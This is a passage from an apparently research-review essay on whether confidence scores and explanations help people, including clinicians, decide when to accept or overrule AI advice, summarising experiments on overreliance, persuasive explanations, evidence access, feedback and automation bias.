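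People seem to want more than a high confidence score before they accept an accusation from an AI system. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive after seeing an AI system's verdict. With the less accurate of two systems, the average gap between people's ratings and the system's was about 6 points when the system was undecided and 40 points when it was very confident that someone was lying. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because a person who ignored the system would also be further from its more extreme verdicts. But when the system was very confident that someone was telling the truth, the gap was only 23 points.

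How often users meet confident errors depends on how well a system's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results for language models and found that AUROC, a measure of this separation, was usually between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut that to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but this would mean withholding more than half of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 of them right, users would see fewer than 375 right ones and up to about 20 wrong ones, all with high scores.

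## Experiments in which people see explanations

An explanation might warn users about errors that a system makes with high confidence, which the confidence score can't do. If a system labels a scan malignant with 99% confidence but its heatmap highlights a ward tag, seeing the heatmap gives a radiologist a reason to overrule the system. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI system's answer. On average, explanations help very little, although the results vary between tasks.

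### The average effect

Haag combined the results of 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. The comparison that matters most here involved 7,706 participants. Some saw an AI system's answer with an explanation, such as feature weights or similar past cases, and others saw the answer without one. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag measured the benefit of explanations in standard deviations:

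effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without them) / standard deviation of accuracy

Adding explanations to AI answers improved people's performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.16. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this effect would raise average accuracy by 0.9 points, for example from 76% to 76.9%. If accuracy also follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. In a separate comparison, people who saw AI answers with explanations did better than people with no AI help by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the answers.

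Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was only 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Chance could easily produce an effect of 0.05. The most common problem was that researchers didn't report how they had assigned people to groups. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature weights, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but chance could account for these differences.

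Accuracy can also stay the same while overreliance rises. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, a user accepts 64 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 12 wrong answers, so she is right 76 times. With explanations, she accepts 68 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and rejects the other 8 wrong answers. She is still right 76 times, but she now follows 60% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. Researchers who measured only her accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

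Haag's comparison groups also varied. In some studies, the people without explanations saw only the system's answer, while in others they saw a confidence score too. Because the pooled figure combines both, we need experiments that compare scores and explanations directly to learn whether an explanation is better than a score, or worth adding to one.

### Explanations compared with scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang et al., 2020) reports two experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but this alone didn't improve their decisions. The researchers suggest that people may also need knowledge the model lacks, so they can correct its errors. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested confidence scores with and without explanations. People who saw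 the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people or the AI alone, and adding an explanation didn't improve their performance further.

*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025) found the same for accuracy, and also tested what people had learned about the model. Its 112 participants judged whether individuals earned more than $100,000. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence, and a third saw its confidence and its success rate for each income class. The fourth group saw all of this plus feature weights for the individual and for the model as a whole. The model was right in 75% of cases.

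All three groups that saw confidence scores did significantly better than 75%, while the group that saw only predictions didn't. The group that also saw feature weights was no more accurate than the other two with scores. In a quiz about the model afterwards, 64.3% of the feature-weight group correctly identified which feature had mattered most for a particular person, and nobody in the other groups did. The feature-weight group was also better at predicting the model's output for a new person and at choosing a change that would alter it, but no better at judging whether a prediction was wrong.

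These participants could predict the model's behaviour, which is what a developer looking for failure regions needs, but they couldn't use that knowledge to spot an error in the case before them. But the quiz had only two questions about errors, and each group had about 28 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. When both the participant and the model were confident, seeing the model's advice slightly lowered accuracy, though the drop was significant only in the group with feature weights.

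*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's confidence and one of two kinds of explanation: feature weights for the case, or a more general summary of the model's rules. When the advice was right, the odds of a correct decision were 2.8 times as high with high confidence as with low confidence, and 1.5 times as high with feature weights as with the summary. Confidence had the larger effect, but it worked by getting people to accept good advice.

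When the advice was wrong and the AI's confidence was low, feature weights reduced overreliance from about 28% to 11% among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but raised it from about 17% to 24% among those who do. Perhaps people who like to think found reasons in the weights to believe the answer. But this pattern comes from only 133 decisions. Every participant also saw some explanation, so there was no comparison group for testing whether either kind was better than none.

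### Puzzles and legal arguments

Most of these experiments used tables of facts about people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Ruth Cohen and colleagues compared explanations with probabilities on two different kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 students chose the missing panel in grids of shapes. In another, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

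Each group had 20 students, who solved ten problems each. Where the students had AI advice, it was right on six problems and wrong on four. One group saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, and another saw it with a probability for every option. The researchers measured how often students agreed with right answers, and how often they recovered from wrong ones by rejecting them and choosing the right option. Accuracy follows from these two rates:

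accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × error recovery

| | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, written explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, written explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
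| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw explanations and those who saw probabilities had similar accuracy, but the first group recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers and the second from 30 of 80. This is weak evidence that probabilities are better, because the p-value was .055 and came from a test of all four groups with AI help, not just these two. The explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a small network built for such puzzles, so the two groups may have faced different mistakes.

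The LSAT results favour explanations. Students who read the AI's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, and they were significantly more accurate than every other group. They also recovered from more errors than students who saw probabilities (38 of 80, compared with 28). This difference is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake.

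The students who saw explanations scored 25.5 points higher than those who saw probabilities, mostly because they accepted more of the AI's right answers. That accounts for 20.5 points of the gain (0.6 × 34.2), and correcting more of its errors accounts for the other 5 (0.4 × 12.5). They still missed more than half of the AI's errors. An explanation that makes people trust a system more can raise accuracy a lot when they had been rejecting too many of its right answers.

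The comparison also depended on the quality of the probabilities. ChatGPT-5, which answered the LSAT questions, often gave wrong answers a very high probability. The network that solved the visual puzzles often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave students more of a warning. The results for the two tasks may therefore differ partly because the probabilities were useful for the puzzles but not for the LSAT questions.

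People can still make poor decisions when an AI gives them useful probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of applying a simple rule to the visual puzzles: use the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities is large enough, and otherwise keep the answer of the student who had seen the probabilities. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Nobody has tested the rule on new students, but the calculation suggests that the probabilities contained information the students didn't fully use.

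The experiment in which students relied too little on an AI system that was right about 76% of the time also used visual puzzles. After seeing the system's answer to a puzzle, the 27 students saw an explanation as either text or a heatmap. Their accuracy barely changed after the explanation, from 49.8% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

### Explanations written to persuade

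In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-written explanations make people accept more of an AI's mistakes. The 320 participants predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

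The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and lower accuracy, but accuracy didn't change significantly. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but the increase was significant only for the neutral style. It was smaller for the persuasive style and tapered off for the extreme one, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language.

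When the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. That would explain why accuracy didn't rise with reliance, even though the AI was right about 70% of the time. They hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. A smaller share of people beat the AI with the two persuasive styles (22.5% and 23.8%) than with the prediction alone (30.0%), but this difference could be due to chance.

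The experiment offers some reassurance about deliberate persuasion but less about ordinary explanations. A plain paragraph of reasons was enough to make people follow the AI more, without helping them choose better when to follow it.

### Explanations that people can check

Written explanations helped with LSAT questions but not with predictions about income. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer the leading account of such mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions when it lets people verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. Sudoku is an extreme case, because solving a puzzle may take half an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two.

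Whether a person checks an AI's answer can depend on how much effort checking takes. Suppose a right answer to a yes-or-no question is worth 10 points to her and a wrong one is worth nothing. The AI is right 60% of the time, so accepting its answer without thinking is worth 6 points on average. Finding out the truth is worth 10 points minus the effort, so it is the better choice only if the effort is less than 4 points. If solving the problem herself takes 7 points of effort, she will accept the AI's answer. If an explanation lets her check the answer with 2 points of effort, she will check it and catch the errors.

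Explanations make no difference in this example if the problem is easy, because someone who can solve it for 1 point of effort will do so anyway. Higher stakes can also make an explanation unnecessary. If a right answer is worth 20 points, accepting the AI's answer is worth 12 and solving the hard problem is worth 13, so she will solve it herself.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn. This is good evidence that overreliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to put into checking the AI. But a maze solution is unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace the highlighted path and see whether it runs into a wall.

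This account fits most of the other experiments. A written argument about an LSAT question uses the same words as the question, so a reader can compare the two. With a written description of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. Explanations of income predictions give the reader nothing to check, because learning that marriage raised the predicted income doesn't show whether this married person earns more than $100,000. The people in an earlier experiment who corrected boxes on blurred photographs did well because they could see whether a box covered the face.

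One of Cohen and colleagues' results is harder to explain by ease of checking. Expert explanations of the same LSAT questions should have been as easy to check as the AI's, but students who read them recovered from only 36.2% of errors, about the same as with probabilities. The AI's explanations may have been clearer, and students rated them higher for clarity. But nobody measured how much effort either kind took to check, so this account was partly devised after the results were known.

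A quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides examples of checking in practice. The 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. For some questions, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and finally gave the team's answer. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The answer is nitrogen, number 7, because boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9.

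One system made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. A team that went by the scores would have chosen carbon, but anyone who read the explanations could find the mistake in seconds. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer.

Over the whole tournament, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Teams switched from a wrong answer to a right one 12% more often when explanations referred to specific clues in the question. Confidence was much less useful, since choosing the more confident answer when humans and AI disagreed did little better than chance. The AI confidence scores came from 16 systems built by different people, so they may not have been comparable.

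The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been better or had easier questions. The presence of quotations in an explanation was also a good predictor of whether a team would choose it, but the best predictors of a correct answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. A system could therefore persuade people by quoting the question without reasoning well about it.

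### Access to the evidence

If checking is what helps, a system could give people the evidence for its answer without an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged eight factual claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty, and participants could open the two documents it had used. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

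One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also read an argument for the verdict. A third also read an explanation of what made the system more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents.

| Share of verdicts that people used | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Account of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
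| Verdict and percentage only | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The percentage did affect people, who used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But they named the documents as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions and the percentage for only 31.0%. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% clicked on them, so people may be much more likely to read evidence when it is one click away on the same page.

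Explanations partly replaced checking the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Encouragingly, this saved effort without a clear rise in overreliance. But people who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the documents less, so those who most needed to check its answers may have been the least likely to do so.

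Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions. Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources. Some participants then took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, so including statistics could make a misleading document more convincing. Jingyi Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment, so it is not independent evidence.

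Evidence of this kind helps people differently from the explanations that critics of confidence scores have in mind, which would show why the system gave its answer. To catch a wrong answer, a user needs reasons for or against it, and these need not be the system's own reasons. A document about windmills can help a user check an answer about them, and it would be just as useful if the system had ignored it and guessed. A reader can also check the arithmetic about boron and fluorine without knowing whether the AI worked out its answer that way.

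Many high-stakes decisions can't be checked this way. A loan officer can confirm an applicant's income, but no document records whether the applicant will repay. An explanation of such a prediction can reveal that the system used a wrong fact or ignored an important one, but it doesn't let the officer verify the prediction itself.

### Learning from feedback

People might still learn over time which explanations go with wrong answers if they find out when the system was wrong, but most experiments don't give them the chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review and found that only ten included groups that were told the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

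The figures here compare people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A negative figure means the combination did worse. When people had explanations but no feedback, the figure was −0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it was 0.3, but the plausible range, −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. Feedback made no clear difference to people who had no explanations.

This suggests that explanations may need feedback to be useful, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from groups with feedback. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the difference might come from other differences between the studies. The negative figure also doesn't mean that explanations did harm, because people will do worse than a much more accurate AI system whenever they reject much of its advice, with or without explanations.

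The experiment on persuasive explanations counts against a simple version of this idea. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each of 20 decisions whether they were right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, or the facts about a student may be poor predictors of who will pass. Berger and colleagues point out that feedback helps only when people can see features that predict the outcome.

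As the tournament went on, the quiz teams did get better at choosing between their two AI systems when the systems disagreed, picking the right one 75.0% of the time, up from 27.1%. They saw the results of their choices within minutes and had several rounds to learn which systems to trust. Few people who make high-stakes decisions get such quick and complete feedback.

### Deciding when to hand over a task

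Explanations can also help people before they see any answer, by changing what they think of their own abilities. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes an experiment in which 149 German estate agents chose, for each of four flats, whether to predict the asking price themselves or leave it to an AI system whose prediction they couldn't see. Beforehand, half of them saw charts of how the system generally used features such as living space and year of construction. The rest saw no explanation.

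The agents were badly overconfident. Those without charts expected 54.2% of their predictions to come within 10% of the asking price, but only 10.8% did. Those with charts expected 43.7%, and 14.4% did. Their overconfidence was 14 percentage points smaller, mostly because they expected less of themselves. The improvement in their predictions could have been due to chance, and they didn't think significantly better of the AI.

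In this experiment and another with 200 finance and insurance professionals, people who had seen explanations handed more tasks to the AI and were better at choosing which ones. The effect appeared mainly when the system's logic differed from their own. For example, an agent who had paid little attention to a building's age might see that the system gave it a lot of weight, and wonder what else she had missed.

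The explanations helped by giving the agents a reason to doubt themselves, and in this case the doubt was justified. The benefit can't have come from checking, because the agents had no answer to check and received no feedback until the end. If the system had relied on a shortcut, an equally surprising explanation could have led a competent agent to abandon a sound judgement.

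## Experiments with clinicians

People who judge strangers' incomes may know too little to use an explanation well. Doctors should be better able to, because they know which signs of a disease are genuine.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice when a model relies on the wrong information. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six of the cases, they also saw a model's predictions. Three of these cases used an ordinary model and three used a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

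University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
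|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained only about two of the 11 points they lost to the biased models, and even that could be due to chance, although the margin of error allows a benefit of up to 7.2 points. Yet pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a model that relies on bones should be one of the easiest faults to recognise. Some clinicians may have thought the heatmap was imprecise, since it showed which areas the model used but not that the model was estimating age. A plain statement that the model relied on age would have been easier to act on, but the experiment didn't include one.

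### Explanations in a doctor's own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that lists the signs it finds in an image. Dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of moles and melanomas with the signs they use themselves, such as black dots near the edge, and the system learned to detect these signs. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two, so the signs it lists are part of how it reaches a diagnosis, unlike a post-hoc explanation.

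In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The second increase could easily be due to chance. But the explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Clinicians also agreed with more of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations (67.9% compared with 63.0%), although this increase wasn't statistically significant. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the changes.

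The benefit of the explanations rose slightly with experience. Clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin, did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they saw explanations. This fits the idea that an explanation helps people who can check it. A specialist can look for the black dots, while a beginner may have to trust the system that they are there.

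These results are fairly typical. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong, because they convinced clinicians to accept it. Haag found a small average effect, and medical knowledge doesn't seem to make it large.

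An explanation tailored to the patient may be the most misleading kind. *When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021) discusses an experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a simulated model. Wrong recommendations with explanations led to worse choices than no recommendation, and the harm was greatest when the explanation highlighted features of the particular patient. McCradden suggests that such explanations make the recommendation seem to reflect everything a doctor would consider, when it reflects only the risk that the patient will stop treatment.

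### Experience and wrong advice

Experienced doctors might not need an explanation to recognise bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

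| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that inexperienced ones did, but they still failed to correct more than half. Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the table doesn't show how much of each gap came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from right ones raising it.

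Experience protected readers better against the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers of brain scans. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With so few readers, one expert who trusted the AI too readily could have changed the result.

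A false alarm shows a doctor where to check, but when the AI misses something, she has to find it unprompted and may not look as hard. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. They typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly indicated that there was none. They were also less likely to look at the cancers the AI had missed, and looked for less time when they did. A heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI's output would hardly have helped, because it would probably have highlighted other parts of the image.

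Doctors can also ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, when dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The AI helped them correct 139 mistakes but led them to make 82 new ones, so their accuracy barely rose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial with a similar problem. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

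Jackson and colleagues found that experts generally trusted AI less than other clinicians did. Experts and less experienced clinicians benefited about equally from AI in nine studies, the less experienced benefited more in six, and experts benefited more in two. Scepticism protects an expert who is more accurate than the system, but it makes her decisions less accurate when the system is better than she is.

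### Step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, making 2,020 assessments in all. The cases came from a medical journal's picture quiz, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

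The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list was significantly better than no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors tell when to follow the model and when to overrule it.

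Their own figures support only part of this conclusion. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, counting only the first diagnosis on the list:

| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
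| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with faulty reasoning and 30.6% of the time when it came with none. Reasoning therefore helped them reject errors more often than the list did, but no more often than a bare diagnosis. They also don't seem to have relied much on whether the reasoning was sound, since they accepted a right diagnosis with faulty reasoning 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than one with correct reasoning.

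Some of the 7.2-point gain probably came from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Suppose the two versions differed on just one case. About 90% of radiologists accept a right diagnosis. About 30% accept a wrong one, so at most 70% can be right when GPT-4 is wrong. The extra right diagnosis would raise accuracy on that case by 20 to 90 points, or 1 to 4.5 points averaged over all 20 cases.

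Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Among these cases, the advantage of reasoning was no longer significant. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 95.8% with the list. But these percentages apply to only eight of the 20 cases, too few to rule out a real benefit.

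The other check used all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high when the model gave its reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.016). So the reasoning probably helped. The table suggests it did so by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, much as written explanations did for students answering LSAT questions.

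Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed its first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when that diagnosis and its justification were wrong, even though doctors use such lists to remind themselves of alternatives. The list put the right diagnosis first in 13 cases and lower down in three more. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Its wrong first diagnoses may also have been more plausible, since the model was wrong about different cases in different formats. With reasoning, the model gave only four wrong diagnoses, so one obvious mistake could have changed the 30.4% considerably.

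### Shuffled and corrected explanations

Researchers can also test whether clinicians use what an explanation contains by replacing it with nonsense. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that recommends insulin doses in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Eight clinicians first chose doses for 40 cases on their own, then with the model's recommendation, and then with an explanation of how factors such as earlier blood-sugar readings had affected it. The stages were at least a week apart.

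The clinicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommendation, and 0.89 with both the recommendation and its explanation. The additional improvement with the explanation could be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence rose at each stage, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of ten.

In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that factors no longer matched their effects. The system's benefit, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for the four junior clinicians. This suggests that the clinicians did read the explanations. But the recommended doses still came from the same model, so a clinician who rejected a good dose because of the mismatch would have been worse off. With only eight clinicians and ten cases, the result points to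 a possible risk but isn't a reliable estimate of its size.

The unshuffled explanations have a more serious problem. After three specialists reviewed early versions, the researchers added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. They applied these constraints to the explanation method, not to the model that chose the doses. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a smaller dose of insulin, and the original explanation counted this as a reason to lower the next dose. That made no medical sense, so a constraint changed it into a reason to raise the dose.

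After these changes, the overlap between the explanation's top ten factors and those the experts considered most important rose from 59% to 81%. The changes make explanations easier to accept, but they could also hide what a doctor needs to know. If the model really had used the rise in blood sugar the wrong way round, the corrected explanation would have concealed a fault that the original revealed. Changing the tag model's explanation in the same way would produce a heatmap centred on the lesion.

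### Confidence scores shown to clinicians

Jackson and colleagues' review covered work up to May 2025. Only two of its 45 studies showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In the first, from 2019, clinicians saw a certainty index with a computer's reading of a heart tracing. The index improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it was very high, possibly because they trusted the computer too much. The second, from 2024, used chest X-rays. When the AI's certainty was low, an explanation helped experts but not non-experts.

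Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) directly compared scores with and without explanations in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. They asked 31 medical geneticists to look at 18 photographs of faces and decide whether each person had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists answered first on their own and then with AI help. Eighteen of them saw the AI's probability for each answer. The other 13 also saw a heatmap and a chart of which parts of the face had counted most.

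| Change in accuracy after AI help | Probabilities | Probabilities and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (12 faces) | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| AI wrong (6 faces) | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |

Wrong predictions did almost exactly the same harm in both groups, so neither the probabilities nor the added explanations gave the geneticists noticeable protection. The explanations did seem to make them more doubtful, since confidence after a wrong prediction fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale in the group with explanations, compared with 0.06 in the group without. This doubt didn't lead to better diagnoses. The groups were small, and no group saw the AI's answer without probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the probabilities helped.

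In the melanoma experiment, clinicians saw the system's certainty and its explanations at the same stage. The level of certainty had no visible effect on their trust, which averaged 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly higher when the system was confident (7.82) than when it was uncertain (7.69).

A system could also explain its uncertainty instead of its answer. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a test in which experts first saw a blood cell image with the model's label and an uncertainty score, then an explanation of the uncertainty. The score alone did not prevent overconfidence in the model's predictions. Adding the explanation generally raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. Its effect was mixed for wrong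 predictions with low uncertainty, which the score can't flag.

Still, a score might help with some mistakes that doctors make now. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in the gullet with an AI that showed no probabilities. When wrong guidance led them to change a right answer, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable, which a low score could have shown them. A doctor's own confidence is not a substitute for a score. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't reflect the difference.

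A wrong AI risk estimate can badly mislead an inexperienced clinician. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a sentence interpreting it. In about half the readings, the researchers had deliberately made the percentage wrong by 33 to 80 points.

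Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time when given a sensible risk percentage and 45.3% of the time when given a wrong one. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Trainees in their fourth and fifth years hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). They rated their confidence in the wrong percentages at one out of five, while the junior trainees typically gave them three. The senior trainees could recognise a bad estimate because they already knew roughly what the risk should be, so they also needed the estimate less.

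This experiment tested false numbers rather than a calibrated score, and the sentence beside each number may have accounted for some of the effect. It does show that if a distribution shift made a hospital's scores unreliable, the doctors who depend on them most could be the least likely to notice.

### What vignettes can show

Nearly all these experiments use vignettes, which are descriptions or images of cases whose right answer the researchers already know or have agreed on. With vignettes, researchers can control when the AI is wrong and assign explanations at random, which lets them show that wrong advice misleads doctors and compare ways of presenting advice. But these experiments can't establish how many mistakes doctors would make in a hospital.

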